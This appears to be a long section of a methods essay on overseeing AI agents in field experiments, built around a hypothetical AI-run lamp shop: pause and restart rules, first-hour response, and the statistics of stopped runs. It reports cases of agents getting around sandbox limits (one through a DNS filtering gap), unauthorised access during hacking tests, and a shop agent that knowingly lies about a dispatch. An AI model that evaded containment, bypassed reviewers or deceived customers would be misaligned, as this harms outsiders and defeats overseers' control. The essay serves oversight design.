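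The agent has a web browser and could find a public page that lists how many false statements will pause the run, a problem that medicine doesn't have. A prankster could also use the page to trip a limit on purpose. The experimenters can publish the contacts, dates and board members but keep the thresholds sealed until the run is over. On the first day, they can also publish a hash of the sealed file, a short code that would be different if the file changed, so that they can later prove they did not alter it.

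Plans will still change, and someone has to decide whether a change needs approval. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), guidance for applicants dated five months after the university promised stricter review, leaves that decision to the researchers. For projects that cover several studies, they check changes themselves and must apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes". The committee meets about every two months. In their public post about the Reddit experiment, the moderators complained that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each user's personal details without going back to the committee.

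The shop run can divide authority over amendments the same way it does for pauses. Anyone who may pause the run may also tighten a limit immediately, such as by cutting the cap on money owed to outsiders from $500 to $300. Loosening a limit, adding a tool or narrowing a definition takes effect only after two board members agree. Each log entry includes the date, the change, the reason, the approvers' names, and how close the run was to its boundary at the time.

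The last item matters most. Suppose that after the first week staff have found 11 false messages in 100 checks, one short of the 12 that pause the run, and the lead proposes to stop counting wrong delivery dates as false. The lead may have a sensible reason, but the board should see the count of 11 beside the proposal before it votes, and so should anyone who later reads the results.

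## Pausing, restarting and ending a run

When the shop run reaches a limit, the experimenters have to pause it. For smaller problems, they can choose a milder response. The possible responses, from mildest to most severe, are sending the agent a message, taking away one of its tools, adding an approval step, pausing the run and ending it. The milder responses disturb the experiment less, but they depend more on the agent's cooperation.

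### Five responses, from a message to an ending

A message is enough when the agent has made an honest mistake that did little damage. If it wrongly believes the shop delivers to Canada, staff can correct it and delete the line from its notes. But the agent can still repeat the mistake. When the AI Village's hosts told their agents to stop sending unsolicited email, Binksmith told Willison that the agents were changing their approach completely, but the agents kept their email accounts and browsers. After sending a message, staff should check every related reply for the rest of the day and choose a stronger response if the agent repeats the mistake.

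The wording of a boundary also matters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access"). Its Claude models had recently gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to question whether the systems they found were real. In the shop run, "do not promise delivery before Friday" is safer than "the courier cannot deliver before Friday", which the agent may find to be untrue.

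Removing a tool suits harm that comes through one channel the shop can do without, such as the form for issuing credit. It fails when the agent finds another way to do the same thing. On 20 September 2026 OpenAI was training an agent to answer questions from a stored copy of the web. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent wrote code to query other search engines. When that failed, it used a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates web addresses, to reach a public chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that it sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. The shop's agent would not need any such skill, because without the credit form it could still write "I'll take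 $20 off your next order" in an email.

An approval step suits actions that are usually right but harmful when wrong. One person can't check 40 messages an hour, so the step can cover only a few kinds of message. Reviewers can also become too lenient. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer.

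The agent may also try to get around a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes testing the model Astra before its release, just after an automatic reviewer had rejected one of its actions. Astra passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weakness in the set-up to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to bypass the reviewer. The shop's experimenters could run the same test in rehearsal by refusing ten messages and watching what the agent does next. Even if it bypassed none of the ten refusals, its true bypass rate could still be about one in four.

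A pause is right when a limit requires one or when staff do not yet know what is wrong, but the switch can fail. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In the shop run, the agent would send 100 more messages during a delay that long. The operator therefore needs a second way to stop the agent that does not depend on its software, such as blocking its mail server and payment card, and has to confirm that messages have stopped.

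Ending the run permanently removes the agent's access, but the experimenters lose whatever they would have learned in the remaining weeks. The problem can still recur if they start a new run with the same fault. After the September incident, OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with further improvements. A second shop run should have to meet the conditions for a restart before it opens.

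### Stopping without adding harm

Customers still expect their parcels while an agent is paused. At Andon Market, customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to the agent, Luna. The Next Web reports that when Luna was offline, an employee could not take cash, card, PayPal or Venmo from two doctors who wanted mugs, because nobody had authorised it.

In the shop run, a person must be able to use every account the agent uses, including the mailbox, the payment account and the supplier and courier accounts. Staff hold passwords that the agent can't change. Before the shop opens, one of them runs it for an hour with the agent switched off to check whether anything is missing.

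Staff then take over the open promises. If a customer has paid for a lamp and the lamp exists, they send it. If it doesn't, they refund the money the same day and say why. They also answer waiting emails and explain that the shop has paused its AI agent. If the agent lied, calling the pause a technical fault would add a second false statement. The agent may have hired a photographer for its listings, and the experimenters have to pay that invoice on time whether or not the run resumes. This shop has no employees, but an agent that manages staff, as Luna does, would need a payroll that works without it.

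Staff should keep a promise even when keeping it costs more than the goods are worth, because cancelling passes the loss to someone who never agreed to the experiment. They should break a promise only when keeping it would be dangerous, such as when the promised lamp has the wrong voltage.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do harm. It may have told a customer that a refund was on its way but not sent it, or paid a supplier without giving a delivery address. Staff should read its last few actions and finish or undo each one. They also need to check for anything the agent started that will continue without it, such as scheduled emails, adverts and the checkout.

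### The first hour

In the first five minutes of a pause, the operator halts the agent, blocks its mail server and payment card, closes the checkout and cancels anything scheduled. The operator then watches the outgoing mail. At full speed the agent sends a message every minute and a half, so five minutes without one is good evidence that the pause has worked.

Staff then copy the records to storage that the agent cannot reach, before anyone repairs anything. They need the messages, the agent's reasoning and notes, the inventory and the payment history as they stood when the run was paused. OpenAI did not preserve about 10 per cent of the agents' logs from the Hugging Face incident, as Kahn notes. The outside investigators also could not determine why many of the attacking agents had suddenly stopped, though they thought OpenAI had probably shut down the evaluations without realising what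 the agents were doing. The shop's operator should therefore record the time of the pause, the reason and who ordered it.

Staff spend the rest of the hour listing and contacting the people affected. The list includes everyone with an open order, everyone who received the claim that caused the pause, and anyone the agent made a promise to without entering it in the form. Since the shop may owe outsiders no more than $500, at most ten customers can be waiting for a $50 lamp, and one person can telephone all of them within the hour. Staff start with anyone in danger, then call those with the nearest deadlines. They owe each person a correction, an apology and compensation for any loss. The operator also calls the board member on duty, so the wait for a restart decision begins immediately.

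### The pauses of 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI halted some of their evaluations and training after agents acted outside their instructions, and published at least part of what they required before restarting. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack, which led to its first pause, mainly to an internal research model. The pauses show what companies treat as sufficient grounds for a restart. They don't show how to handle outstanding promises to customers, because none of the halted work was a field experiment and no customers were waiting for it to resume.

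Much of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses.

| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Published condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | The three incidents in hacking tests, and AISI's incident | Outside evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | No dates given; over by 31 August | Outside testers commit to sealed test environments, solvable tasks, an explicit scope and live monitoring |
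| Anthropic, training | The same incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; part still paused on 31 August | Software that detects escape attempts, plus manual review of some tasks |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of aligned behaviour |
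| OpenAI, September | The agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Announced 25 September; training resumed 1 October | The gap confirmed as fixed, and further red-teaming |

Both companies restarted only some of their work at first. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided for each type of work whether it could safely resume. It kept its largest run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning but kept some high-risk tasks on hold until someone could review them by hand.

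Anthropic had set a stricter restart condition in April, when it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month because faulty tasks were arriving faster than its reviewers could deal with them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use and reinstated them only once they had been fixed. Each repaired task also had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. Anthropic suspects that the faults it missed contributed to the July incidents.

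In September, OpenAI published two versions of its condition for resuming training. In a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". In its incident report, it said it would wait until it had confirmed the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. Outsiders could in principle check the second version, but not OpenAI's confidence. The second version still doesn't specify how much red-teaming is enough, and it leaves the judgement to OpenAI.

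OpenAI had already restarted its largest run once that summer, and the agent reached the chatbot 23 days later. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. A company that closes one gap can easily conclude that it has solved the problem, which is why Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety non-profit, told the Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a "Band-Aid" and restart quickly.

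OpenAI's testing before the October restart was more demanding. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It also barred internet access. But it did not disclose the restart until 23 October, three weeks later. Around the same time, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

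### Conditions for restarting

The shop's charter allows a restart only when the staff know the cause, have tested the fix and have reviewed the limits, and someone other than the operator has signed.

The first condition is the hardest to meet in full. Anthropic resumed its cyber evaluations while still investigating why its models had acted as they did, and relied on better containment in the meantime. That is defensible for a test in a sealed environment, but the shop's agent has to deal with outsiders to do its job. The shop's staff cannot expect to explain everything a model does, but they need to know where the false statement came from (an old inventory file, a line in the notes or the agent's own choice) and why their checks did not stop it sooner. If the agent chose to make the statement, a new instruction is not enough, and staff have to remove its ability to make that statement.

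To test the fix, staff recreate the situation that caused the pause on a copy of the shop with no real customers, and vary the details. Sixty attempts without the fault would rule out a failure rate much above 5 per cent in situations like those. Anthropic and OpenAI both built tests from their own failures. Anthropic added a hacking exercise that deliberately has no solution within the permitted scope to its pre-release checks. In July, before its August pause, OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. It then turned those failures into new evaluations (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026).

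After a fault, the agent's notes need repair too. The shop's staff can save a copy of the notes every evening and restore the last one that doesn't contain the fault. They then re-enter by hand any orders that came in later, because those customers still expect their lamps. Anthropic did something similar in February, when it saw signs that a model in training was learning to game its rewards. It changed the tasks that had taught the behaviour, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved version.

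When staff review the limits, they check how many people the fault reached before the run stopped. If it reached eight and the limit on a single fault is ten, they may lower the limit to five. If the run paused at the statistical boundary, the likelihood ratio is 20 or more and the run would stop again at the next check, so the board members who sign the restart reset the ratio and the CUSUM to 1. Restarting after such a pause requires two signatures because an unacceptable error rate is not a minor fault.

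A restart can also happen in stages, as it did at both companies. On the first day, the shop's agent might answer existing customers while the checkout stays closed. If staff find no new errors, the checkout opens the next day.

### Conditions for ending instead

Experimenters should write down beforehand when they will stop trying to repair a run, because each new fix will look promising to people who want the run to continue.

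The shop run ends after a confirmed grade 4 event. It also ends if the same fault causes a second pause after the staff have tested a fix, since they evidently misunderstood the cause. A second pause at the statistical boundary ends it too, because an agent at the tolerable error rate would reach that boundary in fewer than 1 run in 10, and twice in fewer than 1 in 100. If staff can neither find the cause of a grade 3 event nor remove the ability behind it, the board has no basis for a restart. If the money owed to outsiders exceeds what the experimenters can pay, the shop must close permanently to new customers while they find the money.

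A run can also end because too little time is left. If a fix gives the agent a new model or tool, the agent goes back to the first small batch, and the three batches take three weeks. After the fifth week, there isn't enough time to complete them and return to full size. Extending the run would expose more outsiders to an experiment that has already gone wrong, and should require a new plan rather than approval to extend the old one.

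After the run ends, the experimenters keep the reserve, the mailbox and the telephone number until they have settled every open promise.

### The shop run's plan in full

The table lists the rules for the shop run, with illustrative numbers. The reserve is $1,500 because the shop may owe $500, and the agent could promise up to $100 more in each of ten emails between two checks of the log.

| Part of the plan | Rule | Who or what carries it out |
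|---|---|---|
| Before opening | The platform gives permission; the raters reach a kappa of 0.7 in a rehearsal week; staff simulate the limits, seal them and publish a hash; a board member times a test pause | Lead experimenter and board |
| Money | A $2,000 float for the agent; a $1,500 reserve it cannot spend | Lead experimenter |
| Small batches | One customer in the first week, five in the second, 20 in the third, then full size | Checkout |
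| Approval step | Safety advice and the first message to each supplier | Operator |
| Hard limits on totals | Spending of $200 a day and $2,000 overall; $500 owed to outsiders and $100 per promise; 40 messages an hour; ten new contacts a day | Payment card, checkout, promise form and mail server |
| Other events that pause the run | Grade 3 or 4; a sign of intent to deceive; an attempt to get around a control; one fault reaching ten people; three unconnected complaints in a day; 15 minutes without logs | Operator or software |
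| Statistical boundary | 20 random messages checked each day; a pause at 5 false in 20, 8 in 50, 12 in 100 or 21 in 200, or when the CUSUM reaches 500 | Operator |
| Noticing | A log check every 15 minutes; a monitor that compares messages with records; a false test message each morning; staff copies of all incoming mail | Operator and software |
| Unanswered alert | A pause after 15 minutes | Software |
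| Grading | The operator immediately, a second rater the same day, a third if they differ | Staff |
| First hour | Cut outward actions, copy the records, list and contact those affected | Operator and staff |
| Restart | Cause known, fix tested, limits reviewed; one signature after a false alarm or minor fault, two otherwise | Board, within one working day |
| Ending | Confirmed grade 4; the same fault after a tested fix; a second pause at the statistical boundary; too little time left | Board, or the lead with written reasons |
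| Renewal | Permission expires every Friday | Board |

Suppose that on Wednesday of the fourth week, the agent tells a customer that six brass lamps are in stock. The inventory shows none, so the monitor flags the reply. The operator is on the phone and does not clear the alert within 15 minutes, so software pauses the agent, which has sent at most ten more messages by then. The operator closes the checkout, copies the records and finds six brass lamps on the shelf. They had arrived that morning, but nobody had entered them in the inventory.

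The statement was true, so there is no trigger event to grade. The operator answers customers who write during the pause. The board member on call checks the delivery note and signs the restart, and the agent resumes after two hours. From then on, staff enter deliveries before each session. The flagged message is not added to the day's sample as a correct one, because if every cleared alarm lowered the likelihood ratio, an oversensitive monitor would make the agent look safer than it is.

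On Tuesday of the fifth week, staff compare the bank records with the checkout after the session. The checkout shows $460 owed to outsiders. But the agent agreed that day to refund two customers $50 each for lamps that arrived broken, and the checkout does not count a refund until the shop pays it. The true total is $560, which exceeds the $500 cap, so the run pauses. The agent did nothing wrong by agreeing to the refunds, but the cap is a hard limit and applies regardless of fault.

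Staff pay both refunds that evening, which makes each loss grade 1 and brings the total back to $460. The lead argues that the breach is over and the agent can start as usual on Wednesday. The board refuses, because the next refund would go uncounted too. On Wednesday staff change the checkout so that it counts a refund as soon as the agent agrees to it, and test the change with ten invented orders on a copy of the shop. They also recalculate the totals for earlier days, find that the shop owed $540 on one day in the fourth week, and add this unnoticed breach to the log. Two board members sign, and the agent returns on Thursday, having missed one session.

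On Tuesday of the sixth week, a café owner asks whether the two lamps she ordered will arrive before her opening on Saturday. The agent notes in its reasoning that it has no dispatch record and that she will probably cancel if it says so. It tells her the lamps left the warehouse that morning. The monitor compares the message with the courier's records and raises an alert, and eight minutes later the operator reads the agent's reasoning and pauses the run. By then the agent has sent at most five more messages.

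The sign of intent is reason enough for the pause. The operator then phones the owner and learns that the agent's message led her to give up a pair of lamps that another shop was holding for her. Because she turned down an alternative, the event is grade 3, and the second rater agrees. The other shop has since sold the lamps. Staff refund her $100 and spend $180 from the reserve on similar lamps, which arrive on Friday. They also search the logs and find that the agent told four more customers their orders had been sent when they had not. Three of those parcels left a day late, and staff send the fourth that afternoon.

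The lead proposes a clear instruction never to invent a dispatch. The board replies that the agent already had the correct information and gave different information anyway, so an instruction would not prevent it from doing so again. A reliable fix would have software write every dispatch notice from the courier's records and block any that the agent writes itself. That is a new tool, so the run would have to start again with one customer. Even if the board signed in time for a restart on Thursday, only 12 working days would remain, and the three batches need 15. Two members vote to end the run after 99 of its planned 160 hours.

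The shop still has eight open orders, worth $400. Staff send five and refund the other three because no supplier can deliver the lamps for them before the shop closes. Staff answer messages in the shop's mailbox themselves until the last parcel has arrived.

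## What intervention does to the findings

The board ended the shop run in its sixth week, so the experimenters will never know whether the agent would have gone on inventing dispatches, or what it would have told customers who caught it. A researcher could object that the experiment was meant to find this out. For the same reason, the AI Village's hosts rarely intervene.

Some failures take weeks to develop. In autumn 2025 it took the Village's agents tens of emails to turn a charity's refusal into a claim that the charity was using their tool worldwide. If the hosts had stopped them at the first false email, they would have recorded one false statement but missed how agents exaggerate it as they copy from one another. But outsiders bear the harm and gain nothing from this knowledge, so the prospect of losing it doesn't justify letting a harmful run continue, though it is a reason to preserve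 as much knowledge as possible when stopping.

Stopping a run makes the measured error rate too high and hides what the agent would have done next. If the run resumes, the experimenters are studying an agent they have changed.

### Why a stopped run looks worse than the agent is

A run reaches the boundary partly because the agent makes mistakes and partly because that day's sample happens to contain more of them than usual. Stopping then leaves the count unusually high, because good and bad luck have no more time to even out.

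The effect is easy to calculate if staff apply the boundary only once, after the first day's 20 checks, and pause the run if five or more messages are false.

| True error rate | Runs that pause | Average rate in runs that pause | Average rate in runs that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 25.7% | 4.9% |
| 15% | 17% | 27.8% | 12.4% |
| 25% | 59% | 31.5% | 15.9% |

Runs that pause show an error rate of about 26 to 32 per cent whether the agent's true rate is 5 per cent or 25, so the measured rate is little guide to how bad the agent is. The pause itself is much stronger evidence, because the worst agent pauses over 200 times as often as the tolerable one. Runs that continue understate the true error rate, by about nine percentage points for the worst agent.

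Checking after every message, as the shop's staff do, doesn't remove the problem. At that boundary, any run that pauses within its 800 checks will have a measured error rate of at least 9.5 per cent. If an agent errs 5 per cent of the time and pauses through bad luck, its measured rate will be at least 1.9 times its true rate.

Medical trials that stop early can also overstate a treatment's benefit. Robertson, Choodari‐Oskooei and colleagues (2023), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, simulated a trial of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness, with one chance to stop early for benefit. When the true benefit was 10 extra patients helped in every 100, the 15 per cent of simulated trials that stopped early showed an average of 18.8, and those that continued showed an average of 8.7.

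Real trials show a similar gap. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that did not. On average, the relative risk (the rate of bad outcomes on the treatment divided by the rate in the comparison group) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20 per cent, the stopped ones would typically report a cut of 43 per cent. For 39 of the 63 questions, the pooled results of the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit.

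The gap was widest in trials that stopped after fewer than 200 deaths or other outcomes, where the ratio was 0.37, compared with 0.88 in trials with more than 500. Once Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference.

Their comparison may overstate the bias, because a pool that leaves out the stopped trials can be biased in the opposite direction. When they added the stopped trials to the pool, the ratio rose to 0.85. They also discuss a review of cancer trials in which results at stopping seldom differed much from later follow-up, and a simulation that found little bias when the true effect was large. They reply that nobody knows beforehand whether the true effect is large. The table above supports both points, since among the runs that pause, the measured rate is closest to the truth for the worst agent.

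Agent runs stop for harm rather than benefit, but Bassler and colleagues consider estimates of harm equally prone to the bias. They found the largest exaggeration when counts were small, and the shop run can pause after as few as three false messages.

The direction of an effect is usually still correct when an experiment stops early. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials. Among those that stopped for benefit, the true benefit was typically about two-thirds of what the trial showed, but the treatment was harmful in fewer than 1 per cent. Stricter stopping boundaries reduced the exaggeration only slightly.

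### Correcting the estimate

Robertson and colleagues recommend choosing an adjusted estimate before the trial starts and reporting it beside the unadjusted one. Few trials do this, and in one review they cite, only 3 of 46 trials that stopped early disclosed any correction. These adjustments also require knowing the rule that stopped the trial. If the shop's operator pauses the run out of worry when the count is four, no formula can account for that decision.

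The shop's staff have a simpler remedy, because they can go back to messages they have not read. By the end of the third day the agent has sent up to 480 messages, and staff have checked 60. After a pause they can check another 100, drawn at random from the rest, in three hours and twenty minutes. Those messages did not affect the decision to pause, so if errors are independent, they give an unbiased estimate of the agent's error rate, accurate to within about seven percentage points for an agent that errs 15 per cent of the time. If errors come in batches, the new sample will include the same bad day. The estimate will then be accurate for the messages customers received, but it may still overstate the agent's usual error rate.

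Experimenters with several runs should pool all of them, including those that stopped, and divide the total number of false messages by the total number checked. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, found that leaving out stopped trials makes the treatment effect look too small and gives the most distorted trials too much weight. Including every trial removed the bias.

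Stopping a run for futility can mislead in the other direction. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* reports that trials stopped because no effect is emerging can substantially underestimate the effect. If experimenters studying how often an agent haggles with suppliers end the run after three weeks because it has hardly ever haggled, they will probably report too low a rate.

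### What a stopped run leaves unseen

The shop run ended after 99 hours without a grade 4 event, so the experimenters know only that the first one would have come later, if at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation. By the rule of three, the record is still consistent with a rate as high as one grade 4 event every 33 hours, or nearly five in the planned 160 hours.

Researchers who study agents in simulations already use methods for censored data. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that haven't made one by step 20 as censored. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) does the same with a version of the marshmallow test, in which agents try not to give in before a time limit. Both use the same cut-off for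 every agent, regardless of its behavior. A field experiment often ends because the agent was behaving badly, which makes it harder to estimate what the agent would have done if the experiment had continued.

Suppose the experimenters repeat the shop run ten times, with these invented results.

| Runs | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First grade 3 event | End of week 2 |
| 2 | Ended by a second pause at the statistical boundary | End of week 3 |
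| 2 | Ended because the grant ran out | End of week 3 |
| 1 | First grade 3 event | End of week 5 |
| 1 | First grade 3 event | End of week 7 |
| 3 | No grade 3 event | Completed all eight weeks |

Three runs in ten had a grade 3 event, but 30 per cent underestimates the risk because it counts the two runs that lost their grant as safe for all eight weeks.

The Kaplan-Meier method counts each run only for as long as someone was observing it. At the end of week 2, nine of the ten runs had no event. At the end of week 5, four of the five still under observation had none, and at the end of week 7, three of four. Multiplying these proportions gives an estimated probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54 that a run goes eight weeks without an event, so the estimated risk of an event is 46 per cent.

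This method treats a run that ended at the statistical boundary like one that lost its grant, as if a grade 3 event could still have happened later. Under the charter it could not, because the run was over. The Aalen-Johansen method allows for such endings, which statisticians call competing events. The event in week 2 contributes 10 percentage points. Two of the nine remaining runs then ended at the boundary, leaving 70 per cent of runs still going. One in five of those had an event in week 5, which adds 14 points. One in four of the remaining 56 per cent had an event in week 7, which adds another 14, for a total of 38 per cent.

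The choice of method can matter much more than it does here. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) examined 186 types of side effect in 17 trials. The simple proportion understated the Aalen-Johansen estimate by up to a factor of three, and the Kaplan-Meier figure overstated it by up to a factor of five. They recommend the Aalen-Johansen method whenever patients are observed for different lengths of time or competing events occur.

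For the shop, the right figure depends on the question. A platform that wants to know how often a run under this plan seriously harms someone needs the 38 per cent. A researcher who wants to know what the agent would do if nobody stopped it for making too many errors needs something closer to the 46 per cent. That figure assumes that the two runs that ended at the boundary would otherwise have gone like the rest, but their agents were making unusually many errors, so the true figure is probably higher. The experimenters should report both figures, how each run ended, and that both figures rest on only three events.

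Researchers should measure time in messages sent instead of weeks, because a paused agent cannot mislead anyone, and an agent with one customer in its first week has far fewer chances to do so than one at full scale.

### Messages as part of the treatment

An intervention that doesn't end a run can still affect the rest of it. In the AI Village, for example, each time an agent acts, its prompt contains its standing instructions, its own notes and recent events, including group chat messages. Every 40 actions, the hosts' software encourages the agent to write down what it wants to remember and start a fresh session with the updated notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent rewrites them. Binksmith says the notes persist even when the hosts set a new goal.

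A single message from the hosts can therefore influence an agent for months, or be lost the next time the agent shortens its notes. The drug industry's international guideline on trial statistics, quoted by Rufibach and colleagues, uses the term "intercurrent event" for anything that happens after treatment starts and affects how to interpret the measurements or whether they exist. A message telling the shop's agent to stop offering delivery to Canada fits that definition well.

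Suppose staff find 8 false messages in the first 200 they check, send the agent a correction, and then find 4 in the next 400. The overall error rate is 2 per cent, but it was 4 per cent before the correction and 1 per cent after it. The experimenters should report the two periods separately, because the second rate reflects the staff's correction as well as the agent's own behaviour. Similarly, Andon Labs' finding that its vending agents made no meaningful profit applies to agents that staff regularly reminded of their goal.

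When an agent improves after staff send it a message, experimenters can't credit the whole improvement to the message. Staff tend to step in after a bad stretch, and a bad stretch is often followed by a better one anyway. To measure the message's effect, experimenters can save the agent's notes and recent context just before sending it, then run several copies in simulation, half with the message and half without.

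The log should contain the exact text of each message, who sent it and why, and what the agent was doing at the time. Each evening, staff should check whether the message is still in the agent's notes. The log should also include refused approvals, changes to tools, repaired notes, pauses and advice from outsiders, because the agent can respond to all of them. The AI Village posts its steering messages in the agents' group chat and has released over a year of transcripts, so other researchers can check what followed each message.

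### Continuing without the outsiders

After a stop, the experimenters can let the agent continue in a copy of the shop where another AI model plays the customers. The copy can start from the records that staff saved at the pause. The experimenters could simulate the shop agent's remaining 61 hours in 20 separate runs. If the agent invented dispatches in 15 of them, the false reply to the café owner was unlikely to be a one-off.

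The starting point matters a good deal. Zhao and colleagues tested agents in a closed computing environment and counted how often they broke its rules. In one test, a second agent took over from a first. The harm rate was 17.8 per cent when the second agent started in a clean workspace and about 11.8 per cent when it started from the workspace the first had left, compared with 11.5 per cent in live runs. These tests used open-weight models from one family. They support starting from a saved state, but not the assumption that a model can imitate a shop's customers.

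A rerun has to simulate the customers, because nobody can save and restore the real ones. The café owner gave up lamps that another shop was holding for her, but a simulated customer has nothing to lose. Since grades depend on consequences for real people, a simulation can show whether the agent deceives again but not how serious the result would be. Simulated customers may also be more patient than real ones, and the agent may suspect a test if nobody ever phones or posts a bad review.

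The experimenters can partly check the simulation's accuracy by starting another one from notes saved a week before the pause and comparing it with what actually happened that week. If the agent made false statements in 4 per cent of real messages and 1 per cent of simulated ones, the simulated customers are probably easier to deal with than real ones. The simulated copy of the agent also needs to be cut off from real email, payments and the internet, because AISI's agents reached strangers during what their testers thought was a simulation.

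The alternative is to keep the real customers but have staff review each of the agent's drafts before it is sent and replace any that are unsound. If staff had held the reply to the café owner, they would have recorded the agent's false claim of dispatch and its reasoning, and she would have been told the truth and kept her other lamps. Such a draft is better evidence than a simulated message because a real customer's question prompted it.

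The evidence weakens after staff first replace one of the agent's messages to a customer. If they tell the agent, they reveal that someone is reading its mail, and if they don't, its next message will build on a statement the customer never saw. Either way, they can't learn whether the customer would have believed the lie in the original message, or whether the agent would have defended it when she complained.

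A refusal can also lead to other harm. Zhao and colleagues tested a check that refused risky actions but let the agent try again. Assuming that each refusal ended the matter, they predicted harm in 24.5 per cent of episodes, but in live runs it occurred in 28.8 per cent. The shop's experimenters should therefore study what the agent does after a refusal as well as the draft.

The shop's staff can't hold every message for review for long, because checking a full day's drafts takes longer than the session lasts. They could do it for a day or two after a restart, with fewer customers, and use simulation only for runs that have ended. Neither method shows how real people and an agent change each other's behaviour over several weeks, and after a serious breach the experimenters have to accept losing that evidence.

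### Whether to tell the agent the rule

Telling the agent about the stopping rule might protect customers if the agent then checks the inventory more carefully to avoid a pause. The agent might instead become so cautious that it hardly trades, or learn to hide its mistakes from staff. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, agents told about a check abandoned their tasks more often than predicted from the records of agents that had not been told. Zhao and colleagues also cite 2025 research suggesting that models can detect signs of being tested, so not telling the agent does not guarantee natural behaviour either.

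The instructions for the shop's agent should say that it may not invent stock or dispatch dates, and that staff read its messages and can halt it. The instructions should leave out the thresholds, because an agent told that the run would pause at five false messages in 20 could treat four as acceptable. If it asks for the numbers, staff can avoid lying to it by saying that there are limits but that they won't disclose them.

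Experimenters who want to know how an agent behaves when it believes nobody is watching will also have to leave the monitoring out of its instructions. The spending caps, the promise form and the operator's switch will still protect customers, because they work whether or not the agent knows about them. But the first pause may reveal the monitoring, for instance by leaving a gap in the dates of the agent's messages. The experimenters should analyse the period after that pause separately, as they would after sending the agent a message.
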